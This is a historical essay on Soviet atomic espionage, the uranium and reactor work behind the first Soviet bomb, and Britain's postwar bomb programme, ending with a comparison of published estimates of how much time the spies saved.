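The Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design in September 1951. Khariton described it to Higgins as much smaller than the American one and twice as powerful, which would mean a yield of around 40,000 tons of TNT. A smaller bomb is easier for an aircraft to carry, and a more efficient one gets more energy from scarce plutonium. According to Zhang, the Soviets tested another bomb, which used both uranium-235 and plutonium, on 18 October.

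Copying saved less than the two years between the test of the copy in 1949 and the test of the Soviet designers' own bomb in 1951. The designers spent much of 1946 to 1949 getting the copy to work, and they would have finished their own design sooner if they had spent those years on it. They also had very little plutonium. Khariton, speaking from memory more than forty years later, suggested that the shortage left Moscow with no bombs at all between the two tests. If he was right, the copy gave Stalin a successful explosion in 1949 but no usable weapon for some time after it.

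But the 1951 bomb was not fully independent of the spying. Its designers had spent years learning implosion from a design that worked. They could improve on the American bomb because they understood it, and they had learned this partly by checking what Fuchs sent.

### Spies or scientists

For decades, Soviet officials had dismissed talk of Fuchs as imperialist propaganda, and most scientists on the project believed they had done everything themselves. They learned otherwise around the end of the Soviet Union. Holloway recalls that this was awkward, particularly because Khariton had known much of the intelligence and never told them. Meanwhile, intelligence veterans were claiming their share of the credit. Shamberg, an economist who had worked in the Soviet academic system, complains that some publications present KGB spies, rather than scientists and engineers, as the fathers of the bomb.

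In *The Khariton version* (1993), the physicists Khariton and Smirnov rejected the claim that Soviet intelligence, rather than Soviet physicists, had been responsible for the first Soviet bomb. According to *Soviet scientists speak out*, published in the same issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, they made this case in a lecture at the Kurchatov Institute, citing the work Soviet nuclear physicists had done before 1941.

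Both sides had something to gain. The officers belonged to a service whose reputation had collapsed along with the state it served, and the atomic spies were its greatest success. The physicists had spent their careers in secret, and just when they could finally talk about their work, they were being told that they had only copied someone else's design. So it matters that Khariton conceded to Higgins that stolen American plans had brought the first test forward by years, and that he regretted never having thanked Fuchs, whom he called "a great man". He was angrier about claims that spies had also produced the Soviet hydrogen bomb.

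Mark Kramer, who directs Cold War studies at Harvard, says in The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* that espionage steered the Soviet scientists away from false leads and helped them "a lot more than they were willing to acknowledge". The plutonium gun is a good example of a false lead. But Kramer's complaint does not fit Khariton very well, given what Khariton told Higgins.

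Zhang concludes that the Soviet Union could have completed all the research alone, but with considerably more time and resources. There is little dispute that the first bomb's design was American and that Soviet scientists and engineers had to make it work. The physicists' strongest evidence is the 1951 bomb, which was smaller and more powerful and came two years after the first test. A group that could only copy would not have produced it. The intelligence officers have the better argument about 1945, when they knew more about how to build a plutonium bomb than any Soviet physicist could have found out independently.

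### How much Seborer and Koval added

The evidence on Fuchs and Hall is strong. Fuchs confessed, and Soviet documents show material from Los Alamos arriving in Moscow. A decrypted Soviet cable names Hall, and he said in a 1998 television interview that he had decided to give atomic secrets to the Russians to break the American monopoly. There is no comparable evidence on Oscar Seborer or George Koval.

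Seborer certainly spied, but what he handed over is conjecture. The Moscow Times, following the *New York Times*, reports that he passed on sensitive information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946. Klehr and Haynes, however, were still waiting for the US government to declassify files on what his work involved. Even if he gave away everything he knew about the firing circuit, there is no evidence that Khariton's laboratory used it.

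After Putin honoured Koval in 2007, the Russian defence ministry's newspaper said his information had helped make the initiator for the first Soviet bomb. This is plausible, since the American initiator used polonium from Dayton, where Koval had worked. But the newspaper belonged to the same ministry as the GRU, which had run him, and it did not publish his reports. Fuchs also knew how the initiator worked. If Koval added something that Fuchs couldn't, it was probably about producing and handling polonium, but historians can't confirm this until they can read what he sent.

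## Uranium, reactors and the making of plutonium

Khariton learned from the stolen drawings how a plutonium bomb worked, but the Soviet Union still needed uranium to make the plutonium. According to Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, Kurchatov asked for 200 tons of pure uranium metal, 50 for an experimental reactor and 150 for a larger one that would produce plutonium. In May 1945 his laboratory had seven tons of uranium oxide. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that when Stalin ordered the crash project three months later, nobody in Moscow knew where the rest of the uranium would come from.

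### Groves and the world's uranium

Before the war, few people wanted uranium. Manufacturers used a little of it as a yellow pigment, and companies mined it mainly for the radium found with it. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) describes the problem this caused for Soviet geologists. The government would not pay for mines until scientists found a practical use for uranium, but they needed more uranium to look for one. The known deposits were poor and scattered across Central Asia. By the end of 1940 the country had 1.5 tons of uranium, and a large search in 1943 and 1944 found no new deposits.

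Meanwhile, Groves was buying up the rest of the world's uranium. The historian Michael Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that Groves's Combined Development Trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, most of it from the Belgian Congo. American troops also removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was about to become Soviet territory, and Groves had American aircraft bomb the plant near Berlin that had made uranium metal for the German project.

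Groves made one exception in 1943, when he let American companies sell a few hundred pounds of uranium compounds to a Soviet purchasing agent (Oleynikov, 2000, *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*). He thought a refusal would reveal that the United States had its own project, and he hoped to follow the shipment to the Soviet laboratory.

Groves's plan was weak because he could only buy the uranium people knew about. Geologists had barely looked for it, and they found it in many kinds of rock once governments would pay almost any price. Groves also couldn't buy ore from land that the Red Army occupied. Gordin thinks the American purchases significantly hampered the Soviet project, which is clearly right for 1945 and 1946. After that, the purchases mattered less and less as Soviet miners produced more each year.

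### The barrels in Neustadt

In May 1945 close to 40 Soviet nuclear scientists followed the Red Army into Germany to look for equipment, specialists and uranium. Kurchatov's laboratory had fewer than 100 staff at the time, and Oleynikov thinks work in Moscow almost stopped for two months.

Khariton and Kikoin, the diffusion specialist, wore the uniforms of secret police colonels while they searched for the uranium. At a former paint factory in Berlin, a bookkeeper pointed them to a building where someone had experimented with uranium. The factory's records showed that a company called Rohes had shipped several hundred tons of it, but not where to. Soviet counterintelligence arrested one of the company's managers, who refused to answer Kikoin but, after a night with the interrogators, named a town called Neustadt. Germany had about 20 towns of that name, ten of them in the Soviet zone, and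 Khariton and Kikoin visited nine without success. In the tenth, Neustadt am Glewe, they found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide at a tannery, in barrels next to the lead the tanners used on hides.

Other teams found more, including nearly 100 tons at the bombed plant near Berlin. Kurchatov wrote in 1946 that the search had brought back a total of 300 tons of uranium oxide and other compounds. According to Khariton, Kurchatov believed that the German uranium had saved a year.

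The quantities make this believable. Uranium oxide is about 85% uranium by weight, so the Neustadt barrels alone held enough for the experimental reactor, which took 46 tons. The full 300 tons held around 250 tons of uranium, and the two reactors together needed 196 tons for their first loads. Medvedev's production figures imply that the Central Asian mines had yielded less than 40 tons of metal by the end of 1947. With only its own ore, the Soviet Union could not have filled even the experimental reactor until 1948. The delay would perhaps have been no longer than a year because new mines in Eastern Europe would have made up some of the difference.

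Oleynikov goes much further and credits German resources as a whole, including equipment and specialists, with saving the Soviets up to five years. He seems to base this on an American forecast that they would need ten years to build a bomb. That forecast was a guess by people who knew little about the Soviet project, so it is a poor baseline.

### Mines in Central Asia and Eastern Europe

The captured uranium was enough to start the reactors but not to keep them supplied. In Central Asia, miners had to dig about 2,000 tons of ore for every ton of concentrate, which was only 40% uranium. Some mines were hundreds of kilometres from the processing plant along mountain paths, and the miners moved the ore by donkey. A donkey carried at most 100 kg, so a ton of concentrate from such a mine took about 20,000 loads.

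Beria's secret police, the NKVD, took over these mines in December 1944 and enlarged them quickly. According to Medvedev, they processed about 10,000 tons of ore in 1945, 176,000 tons in 1947 and more than 600,000 tons in 1950.

Most of the uranium for the early Soviet project came from Eastern Europe. The Soviets knew of the old mine at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia, but they didn't expect much from it. In 1946 they found very large deposits in the Erzgebirge, the mountains on the German side of the same border. German prisoners of war did much of the digging, and Medvedev estimates that nearly 50,000 of them were in the German and Czechoslovak mines in 1948.

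About half of the 600,000 people in the official 1951 count of the Soviet atomic workforce were mining uranium or looking for it. Raw materials had taken only a small share of spending on the American project. The Americans could buy rich Congolese ore that had already been mined, while Stalin had to make up for the lack of such ore with labour.

### Turning ore into reactor fuel

A reactor like Kurchatov's needs very pure uranium metal, and the Soviet Union had made its first kilogram only in the autumn of 1944. The German chemist Nikolaus Riehl did more than any other foreigner to increase production. He had run uranium production for the Auer company, the main German producer, and he spoke fluent Russian because he had grown up in St Petersburg. In May 1945, two Soviet physicists in NKVD uniform found him in a village west of Berlin and asked him to come with them for a few days of discussions,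 but he did not get home for ten years.

Riehl set up production in a former munitions factory at Elektrostal, near Moscow, with equipment that Soviet troops had stripped from his own company. His team first used the methods they knew from Germany, then replaced their slow way of purifying uranium with a faster ether-based method that Riehl had read about in the Russian translation of the Smyth Report.

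Another improvement may have come from spies. A Soviet scientist suggested making uranium metal from uranium tetrafluoride instead of uranium oxide. He didn't say where the idea came from, so Riehl assumed it came from intelligence. But Oleynikov also reports a rival account, that a Soviet institute had tested the process in 1944.

In either case, Riehl and his colleagues still had to make the process work. In November 1946 they found nearly a hundred times the permitted amount of boron in their uranium. Boron absorbs neutrons so strongly that traces of it can stop a chain reaction. One explanation was a bad batch of graphite from a Moscow factory. But Riehl's company had once stored uranium oxide in a shed that had held boric acid, and he suspected that the NKVD men, eager to miss nothing, had swept up dirt from the floor along with the oxide.

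Riehl was the only German whom Stalin's government made a Hero of Socialist Labour after the 1949 test. That seems fair, because his uranium metal went into the reactors that led to the first bomb. The German team had only 14 specialists at a plant that had nearly 10,000 workers by 1950.

### The experimental reactor

Natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction only if a material such as graphite or heavy water slows the neutrons down, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more easily. A heavy-water reactor needs much less uranium, which should have appealed to the Soviet Union because it had so little. Kurchatov still chose graphite, even though the Germans had chosen heavy water.

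Espionage probably influenced Kurchatov's choice of graphite over heavy water for his reactor, although the evidence is indirect. He had read hundreds of intelligence reports on the American project by the time he began designing a reactor in 1943, and the Nuclear Museum notes that the one he built resembled Fermi's in Chicago. Graphite was a good choice because the Soviet Union could make very little heavy water, and a large heavy-water plant designed by a German team did not start until 1952 and never ran well. By August 1945, however, anyone could read in the Smyth Report that graphite worked, so if the spies saved time here, it was mostly during the war, when Kurchatov had no uranium to put in a reactor.

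The experimental reactor started on 25 December 1946 in Moscow. Beria came to watch and was unimpressed. He asked, "Is that it?", and how he could be sure it was running. The reactor was far too weak to make plutonium for a bomb, but it let Kurchatov's team check their calculations and test materials for the next reactor.

### The production reactor and its failure

The production reactor stood in Chelyabinsk-40, a closed city in the Urals. It was a large stack of graphite with 1,124 vertical aluminium tubes running through it. Operators filled the tubes with about 40,000 small uranium cylinders, each in a thin aluminium coat, and cooling water flowed around the cylinders. The chain reaction began in the second week of June 1948.

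A reactor makes roughly a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. At its planned 100 megawatts, the Soviet reactor could have made the six kilograms needed for a Nagasaki-type bomb in about two months, but it fell far short of that rate. According to the Nuclear Museum, it did not work satisfactorily until the autumn. Then the aluminium tubes corroded and leaked, and water soaked the graphite, which slows neutrons properly only when it is dry. Kurchatov had information from the spies, but Medvedev says the leaks were completely unexpected. The operators shut the reactor down on 20 January 1949.

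They could have unloaded it safely by letting the uranium cylinders drop out of the bottom of the tubes into a pool, as the designers had intended. But the fall could split the cylinders' aluminium coats, and damaged cylinders could not go back into the reactor. The Soviet Union did not have another 150 tons of uranium to replace them, and no one was sure that the load already held enough plutonium for even one bomb.

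Beria, Kurchatov and two other senior officials therefore decided to save the uranium. Over 39 days, workers pulled about 39,000 radioactive cylinders out through the top of the reactor, inspected each one and sorted them by hand. Efim Slavsky, the reactor's chief engineer, wrote in his memoirs that all the male staff and thousands of prisoners took part. Kurchatov sorted cylinders himself and received a damaging dose of radiation. Nobody knows how many prisoners fell ill or died.

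Holloway said in 2018 that the Soviets had to close their first reactor for a year. This is hard to fit into the schedule, because the reactor started up only about 14 months before the first bomb test and had to produce the bomb's plutonium in that time. Medvedev's dates suggest that it was closed for months at most.

To extract the plutonium from the uranium, workers left the used cylinders under water for several weeks, until the most intense radioactivity had died away, and then dissolved them in nitric acid at a chemical plant next door. Official figures list 2,089 staff who developed radiation sickness while the complex was starting plutonium production, but exclude the prisoners and soldiers. Brown's *Empire of Calamity* blames managers who cut corners on training, safety and radiation monitoring as they rushed to make the first bomb cores. The encyclopedia article *Soviet atomic bomb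 project* dates the first plutonium metal to mid-1949, and the test followed on 29 August.

### Two years behind schedule

Kurchatov could not have met his original target of 1947 with any bomb design, stolen or not, because his production reactor was still under construction that year. Beria had to write to Stalin that the project would be late, and the new dates slipped as well. Making plutonium was the limiting step, since Khariton's drawings were well advanced more than a year before he had any plutonium.

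The American project went through the same stages in about the same time. Almost 32 months passed between Fermi's first chain reaction in December 1942 and the Trinity test, and Kurchatov took 32 months to get from his first chain reaction to his first test. The Soviets had a production reactor running after about 17 months, compared with 22 for the Americans, but then took almost 15 months to get from the reactor to a bomb, compared with 10 for the Americans.

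The comparison suggests that a country with the plans still has to do most of the work. The stolen information may still have been useful, since the Soviet Union was much poorer than the United States, had just lost 26 or 27 million people in the war, and might have taken far longer without help. Hanford also had three reactors by early 1945, while Kurchatov had one.

### The enrichment plant

Enrichment is a good test of whether blueprints can replace experience. Soviet scientists had favoured centrifuges until Kurchatov read the intelligence in 1942 and turned to gaseous diffusion. According to Oleynikov, Soviet agents then obtained very detailed information on the American method, including blueprints of the Oak Ridge plant.

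The first Soviet diffusion plant opened in 1948 with 6,200 machines and at first produced no enriched uranium. The compressor bearings fit so tightly that they failed when the metal warmed and expanded. Damp air reacted with the uranium gas and left powder inside the machines. Engineers replaced nearly 5,000 leaking compressors and enclosed the workshops to keep the air dry. Even then, the plant could enrich uranium only to 75%, and the designers had to use electromagnets to reach the 90% they wanted. The Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

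German specialists were most numerous in this part of the project. Beria had told Manfred von Ardenne, a physicist with his own laboratory in Berlin, to build the bomb. Ardenne feared that he would never see Germany again if he did, and offered to work on enrichment instead. Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate who had separated gases by diffusion in 1932, worked with colleagues on the theory of controlling the plant. The chemist Peter Thiessen helped to stop the corrosion, and two German teams designed better barriers for the later machines. This work was valuable to the Soviet Union but contributed nothing to the plutonium bomb of 1949.

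The intelligence on diffusion also led Kurchatov to copy the Americans and move away from centrifuges, which turned out to be the better method. Max Steenbeck, another of the Germans, showed in 1948 that a light, cheap centrifuge could separate uranium, and Soviet engineers developed the idea after he left. *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (Podvig, 2011) records that the Soviet Union began replacing diffusion with centrifuges in 1964 and eventually completed the change. Kurchatov was probably still right to choose diffusion in 1942, because the Soviet centrifuge of the time weighed almost a ton and nobody knew how to build a factory that used it.

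### Stalin's priority and forced labour

Gordin thinks Groves was right that too little uranium, ruined industry and a population with other urgent needs would slow the Soviets down. But Groves failed to allow for Stalin, who could put those needs second. Stalin personally signed even minor decisions about the project so that other ministries would not dare to obstruct it. When Riehl complained that someone had sent his vacuum oven to Siberia by mistake, a cargo plane brought it back within two days.

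The effect of coercion is clearest in the mines. Nobody volunteered to work in the Central Asian desert, and at the end of 1944 the entire Soviet uranium industry employed only 500 people. By August 1945 the NKVD had 2,295 prisoners working there, selected from other camps for their experience in mining or chemistry. It also sent Crimean Tatars whom Stalin had deported from their homeland. In 1950, 7,210 of the Central Asian complex's 18,000 workers were prisoners.

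Prisoners built the plants too. By the end of 1947, more than 20,000 were at Chelyabinsk-40 and over 10,000 at Khariton's laboratory in Sarov. Asked in 1989 whether the project had used prison labour, Kurchatov's former deputy Igor Golovin replied, "On the very widest scale!" Even the laboratory in Moscow had a prison on its grounds, in the building that later became the staff club.

Forced labour could speed up digging and building, but it did little for work that depended on knowing what to do. As Mellor points out, the NKVD's prisoners could not find rich ore where none existed. Beria's threats could not make the diffusion plant reach 90% enrichment either. *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* (Holloway, 2004), a review of a book by the industry veteran Arkadii Kruglov, adds that haste damaged the environment and workers' health. The chemical plant at Chelyabinsk-40 poured its liquid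 waste into the Techa river, and for years the authorities let villagers downstream keep drinking from it because a warning would have revealed that the plant existed.

The same secrecy kept many of the prisoners from going free when their sentences ended. In December 1948 the interior ministry ordered 2,000 of them who had finished their work at Sarov to a special camp in the Far East, because they knew where the laboratory was.

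## Britain's own bomb after American cooperation ended

Britain is a useful comparison with the Soviet Union because it acquired much of the same knowledge lawfully. Peierls, Frisch, Fuchs and other members of a British mission had worked at Los Alamos. In August 1946 the United States stopped sharing atomic information, so Britain had to build its own plants. It tested its first bomb on 3 October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union.

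### The wartime promises

In 1941 Roosevelt proposed a joint project, but the British thought they were ahead and showed little interest. Andrew Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* reports that Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had warned him against relying on the Americans to build the enrichment plant. Cherwell said that however much he trusted his neighbour, he did not want to put himself "completely at his mercy". By 1942 the Americans were well ahead. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, told Churchill that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset" and that the country could not build the plants in wartime.

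Churchill and Roosevelt merged the British and American bomb projects in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. They agreed that neither country would use the bomb or tell anyone else about the project without the other's consent. In September 1944, at Hyde Park, Roosevelt also promised "full collaboration" after the war. He told nobody in his government, and the American copy of the document was lost for years among his naval aide's papers, apparently because someone thought that Tube Alloys, the code name for the British project, had to do with naval guns.

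After Roosevelt's death, Clement Attlee, the new British prime minister, needed Truman to promise cooperation on atomic energy. In November 1945 the two men and the Canadian prime minister signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". Britain and the United States soon disagreed about what this meant. According to a US State Department history, the British complained that they were not getting the information they needed for their own programme. The Americans replied that sharing it could damage the United Nations talks on international control.

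The committee that oversaw the partnership deadlocked on 15 April 1946. Five days later, Truman told Attlee that he had never agreed to help Britain design, build or run an atomic plant. Congress was then still debating the law that would forbid such help.

### How much the spies changed the law

Senator Brien McMahon introduced his bill in December 1945, mainly to decide who would control atomic energy in the United States. As The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains, Congress and eventually Truman had rejected an earlier, Army-backed bill because it gave the military too much power. McMahon proposed a civilian commission, and his first draft also allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries.

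Gouzenko's defection became public in February 1946, while Congress was holding hearings on McMahon's bill. Truman and Attlee had known about the defection since the autumn. In *Liminal 1946* (2013), on his blog Nuclear Secrecy, Wellerstein writes that Groves leaked the story to the press, although he was not very worried about a spy ring in Canada. Groves opposed the bill, partly because he thought its security provisions were weak, according to Atomic Archive. This gave him a motive for leaking the story when he did, but it does not prove that he meant to influence the bill.

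The Nunn May case also hurt the scientists lobbying for openness. Nunn May said he had acted from a sense of social responsibility, and Brown points out that this sounded much like what law-abiding physicists were writing in the new *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Congress toughened Section 10 of the bill and changed its title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information".

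Truman signed the McMahon Act on 1 August 1946. It created a category called restricted data, which covered civilian as well as military information, and the penalty for passing it on could be death. The Act made no exception for Britain. British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written days earlier.

The spy scandal probably explains much of the change to Section 10, but less of the break with Britain. McMahon's original draft offered an exchange of scientific information, while Attlee wanted the engineering data for a plutonium plant. Groves, Vannevar Bush and Secretary of State James Byrnes opposed the terms of the November agreement before the public heard of Gouzenko, though what they knew privately of the case may have influenced them. The Americans also had a reason to refuse that was unrelated to spying, since they had paid for the plants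 and saw little to gain from helping another country build them.

Congress also did not know what Roosevelt had promised in the Quebec Agreement. The encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* reports that McMahon told Churchill in 1952, "If we had seen this Agreement, there would have been no McMahon Act." This is hard to believe. In 1947 the administration had to tell a congressional committee that Britain could veto American use of the bomb and was receiving half the uranium from the Congo. Neither concession was popular with those who thought American security depended on the bomb. In January 1948 American negotiators removed the veto and obtained more of the uranium, in return for giving Britain some technical information. If Congress had seen the agreement in 1946, it might have tried to cancel it sooner.

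### Building the plants

Attlee set up a secret committee on atomic policy in August 1945. On 18 December, two days before McMahon introduced his bill, it approved facilities that would make enough plutonium for about 15 bombs a year. The formal decision to make the bombs came on 8 January 1947. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos and watched the bombing of Nagasaki from an observation plane, was to lead the design work, though nobody told him until May.

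The British mission had learned much more about the bomb than about the production plants. Penney's team could stay close to the Nagasaki design, but British engineers had to design their own plutonium reactors. The American reactors were cooled with water and could overheat badly if they lost it, so the Americans had built them far from any city. Britain had few such sites. The engineers preferred helium, but the main supplier was the United States and the McMahon Act ruled out buying it there, so they used air.

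Britain still got some American help after 1946. When the American physicist Walter Zinn visited in 1948, he gave the British crucial information about how neutrons affect the graphite in a reactor. The neutrons knock atoms out of place, which can change the graphite's shape and store energy in it. The British then changed the layout of graphite blocks that were already being machined.

Britain began building two reactors to produce plutonium in September 1947 at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England. The first started in October 1950 and the second in June 1951, but because of errors in the design calculations they made less plutonium than expected. The first piece of plutonium metal from Windscale, in March 1952, was too impure for a bomb. Penney needed enough for a core by 1 August, and he met that date only because improvements to the bomb's design had reduced the amount required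 by 15%. Polonium for the initiator was just as late. The British mission had taken no part in the American work on it, and the British plant for extracting it did not open until June. The bomb exploded in October aboard an old frigate, HMS *Plym*, off Australia, with a force of about 25,000 tons of TNT.

As in the Soviet Union, making the fissile material took longer than designing the weapon. Britain also divided its spending similarly to the United States. Between 1946 and 1953 it spent about £72 million on the organisation that built the plants, £27 million on its research centre at Harwell, and £9.5 million, about 9% of the total, on the weapons laboratory.

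### What Fuchs did for the British bomb

Fuchs worked on the British bomb too. As head of theoretical physics at Harwell, he did nuclear calculations for Penney in 1948 and produced an alternative design. The first bomb Britain tested differed from the Nagasaki bomb in having an air gap between the heavy tamper and the plutonium core. The gap let the tamper pick up speed before it hit the core, much as a hammer hits a nail harder after a swing.

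British politicians knew that Fuchs was valuable. In a House of Commons debate in May 1948, recorded in UK Parliament's *Atomic Energy International Control*, an MP named Blackburn mentioned Fuchs's help as an example of what British scientists had gained from working with the Americans. He also said that Britain would need at least three more years to make a bomb. His estimate was fairly good, since Britain tested a bomb almost four and a half years later.

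There is no good evidence on how much time Fuchs saved Britain. Penney and several colleagues also knew the Los Alamos work first-hand, and they finished the bomb without Fuchs after his arrest in February 1950. The plutonium was late anyway, so his design work probably did more to improve the bomb than to speed it up.

### How long Britain took

Britain needed five years and nine months from its formal decision to its first test. The Soviet Union needed almost exactly four years from Stalin's decree of August 1945. The reactors show where Britain fell behind:

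| Country | Months from first experimental reactor to first production reactor | Months from first production reactor to first test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22 | 10 | 32 |
| Soviet Union | 17 | 15 | 32 |
| United Kingdom | 38 | 24 | 62 |

Britain's first experimental reactor, which started in August 1947, was very small. Its larger one started in July 1948, still 51 months before Britain's first bomb test.

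Britain was probably slower because it committed fewer resources, not because it knew less. It had Fuchs himself, while Khariton had only Fuchs's reports. It had secured an equal share of new Congolese ore in 1946, so it did not have to search Europe for uranium as the Soviets did. But the war had left the country nearly bankrupt, and in early 1947 factories stopped for lack of coal. The plutonium programme officially had "the highest urgency and importance", but its staff were on civil service pay. Penney first asked for 220 people and by mid-1948 needed nearly 500, some of whom had to come from other military projects.

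About six years is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long a capable but poor country would need to build a bomb if it knew the design and did not run a crash programme. A country that had only the design would need longer, because Britain also had American reactor advice and staff who had designed reactors in Canada. A richer country, or one that began full construction as soon as it decided to build, might need less time. The British dates are still a useful check on claims about how quickly the Soviet Union could have built a bomb from stolen plans.

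### Fuchs's arrest and the talks of 1949 and 1950

American officials were considering closer cooperation before the Soviet test. A State Department *Memorandum for the Secretary* of 17 May 1949 set out a plan for talks with Britain and Canada, partly because the agreement on sharing uranium was about to expire. The Soviet test in August gave the Americans another reason to cooperate. By November, according to *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Under Secretary of State (Webb)*, Webb and the British ambassador were mainly having trouble finding a date that suited everyone.

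The Americans offered to keep bombs in the United States for British use if Britain gave up its own programme. The British refused because they thought a first-class power should not depend on others for such weapons. They offered instead to stop making bombs in Britain if the Americans agreed to a full exchange of information and stored some bombs in Britain under British control. This arrangement would have given Britain atomic weapons well before its own target date of late 1952.

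British police arrested Fuchs on 2 February 1950, and the talks stopped. Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, later wrote that they went into "a deep freezer from which they did not emerge in my time". Attempts to revive the talks followed, and in April the Gisborne Herald's *U.S. “Atom Envoy” to Revive Talks with Britain* (1950) reported that Britain was still demanding a full share of atomic secrets and an ample stockpile of bombs.

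It is less clear that Fuchs's arrest prevented an agreement between Britain and the United States. Lewis Strauss, a member of the American Atomic Energy Commission, and two influential senators already opposed the British proposal, and Brown thinks the chance of a joint programme was small before the arrest. *What's the Context?* (2020), by a Foreign Office historian, adds that the arrest did not change the fundamentals of atomic cooperation, which is true in the sense that Britain had little left to lose. But Fuchs had passed every British security check, which made it much harder for American officials to argue that Britain could keep American secrets. The Americans had further reason for doubt in 1951, when Donald Maclean, who had handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington, fled to the Soviet Union.

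### Would Britain have built its own bomb anyway?

The argument that the American ban led Britain to build its own bomb rests largely on remarks by Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary. In October 1946 Attlee's committee was about to reject an enrichment plant because it cost too much. Michael Perrin, an official, recalled that Bevin arrived late and said he did not want any future foreign secretary to be talked at by the Americans as Byrnes had just talked at him. "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack flying on top of it," he said. Brown places this remark at the January 1947 meeting that approved the bomb, but Perrin was in the room and his account fits the October agenda better. At the January meeting, Bevin said Britain "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly of this new development".

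Bevin was still angry about the broken agreements in June 1947. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State* reports that Bevin told the ambassador there was a feeling in London that Washington had not kept the promises made at Quebec and Hyde Park. British policy was more flexible than Bevin's patriotism suggests. According to Truman's account, printed in a newspaper as *Control of Atomic Weapons* (Papers Past), the British position in 1946 was that they should receive either bombs or the data to start making them. Together with their 1949 offer to stop production, this suggests that they might have accepted American-made bombs under British control.

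But the dates are strong evidence that Britain wanted its own bomb before the McMahon Act's ban. Attlee's government approved the plutonium plant in December 1945, before the spy scandal became public and before McMahon's bill existed. A cabinet committee accepted the military chiefs' recommendation to acquire atomic weapons in July 1946, ten days before Truman signed the Act. Cherwell had worried since 1941 about depending on American bombs.

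Attlee explained in 1961 that Britain had needed its own bomb because NATO did not yet exist and the United States might have become isolationist again. More generous American sharing would not have removed this fear, since a future president could have ended it. Churchill trusted the Americans more than Attlee did, and when he returned to office in 1951 he wondered whether Britain needed to make bombs or only to know how. Cherwell soon persuaded him to continue the programme.

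Britain would very probably have sought its own bombs even if Congress had not banned nuclear sharing. The ban mainly affected how it got them. With American plant data, Britain could have built its reactors sooner and with fewer mistakes, and if it had been given American bombs, it might not have made its own for some years. So the case gives only limited support to the idea that tighter security creates additional projects, for bombs or AI. It more strongly supports the narrower claim that shutting out a partner makes an existing project more independent. Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and the United States agreed to share nuclear weapons information with it again in 1958.

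## Estimates of how much time espionage saved

British scientists returned from Los Alamos knowing how the Nagasaki bomb worked, but Britain did not test a bomb until October 1952, so knowing the design was clearly not enough to build one quickly. The Soviet Union was much faster, and most people who have estimated the spies' contribution think its first test would have come one to two years later without them. But they counted different thefts and made different assumptions about what would have happened otherwise, so their estimates are less consistent than they look.

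### The published estimates

The first official figure comes from *Soviet atomic espionage* (1951), a report by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the American programme for Congress. Later writers usually quote it as finding that the spies had advanced the Soviet atomic programme by at least 18 months. American officials had the confessions of Fuchs, Gold and Greenglass, so they had a fair idea of what had left Los Alamos. But they knew little about when Kurchatov's reactors had started or how far his designers had got, and without that information nobody can work out how much a stolen drawing advanced the first Soviet test. The 18 months was an informed guess, and because it was a minimum, the saving might have been much larger.

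Holloway had much better evidence, because he interviewed Khariton and other veterans and used the archives of Soviet scientific institutes. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) reports his conclusion that, on the best estimates, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one. A test between January 1951 and December 1952 would have come 16 to 40 months after the real one, a wider range than the one to two years people often cite. Holloway was more cautious in 2018, when he told the Atomic Heritage Foundation only that the Soviets could have managed without the intelligence, "though I think more slowly".

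The Federation of American Scientists, a group that atomic scientists founded after the war, put the time saved at about two years in its newsletter in the 1990s. It attributed this figure to "some estimates" without saying whose, so the figure may not be independent of the other estimates. It credited the two years to all the Western spies together, including perhaps ten whom nobody had identified.

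Russian estimates mostly concern the bomb design. Shamberg found several Russian publications that estimated that using the American design saved one year. Khariton warned against overestimating what the stolen material had contributed. In *Izvestia* in July 1994, he and Smirnov endorsed a statement by Russia's foreign intelligence service that its work had played "a subsidiary part" in creating the bomb. The statement is fairly credible because the intelligence service had an incentive to claim more. Khariton and Smirnov added that the spies had helped to guarantee the success of the first test. This benefit was separate from saving design time, since a failed test would have used up plutonium that took months to replace.

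Haynes, who has studied the atomic spies with Klehr, thinks the saving was large but gives no number. He told the Nuclear Museum that espionage let the Soviets build the bomb with a fraction of the money, time and manpower that the Americans had needed. The claim about manpower is hard to accept, because the Soviet project employed several hundred thousand people by 1950, while the American one peaked at about 125,000. The claim about time is hard to accept too, because, as Peierls pointed out in The New York Review of Books, the Soviet crash programme took about four years, roughly as long as the Manhattan Project. Haynes has a better case if he means that the Soviets would have needed even more time and labour without espionage, but we cannot estimate how much more from the American figures.

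Wellerstein declines to give a number because Soviet scientists redid all the work independently. His caution is sensible, since even documents that show how Khariton's group used Fuchs's drawings can't show how long the group would have taken without them. But the drawings could still have saved time, because a designer who knows that one arrangement works doesn't have to try the others.

### Why the estimates differ

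The estimates cover different sets of secrets. The one year that Shamberg reports is for the bomb design alone, while Holloway's dates are for a Soviet program with no intelligence about the American bomb. The Joint Committee wrote before the public knew of Hall, Koval or Seborer. Including Hall should not make an estimate much larger, however, because most of what he sent about implosion overlapped with what Fuchs sent.

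Some of the time savings described in this literature did not come from espionage. Kurchatov, for example, thought that captured German uranium had saved a year in building the experimental reactor. Adding this to the year estimated to have been saved on the bomb design does not give a total saving of two years, because different people worked on the reactor and the design at the same time.

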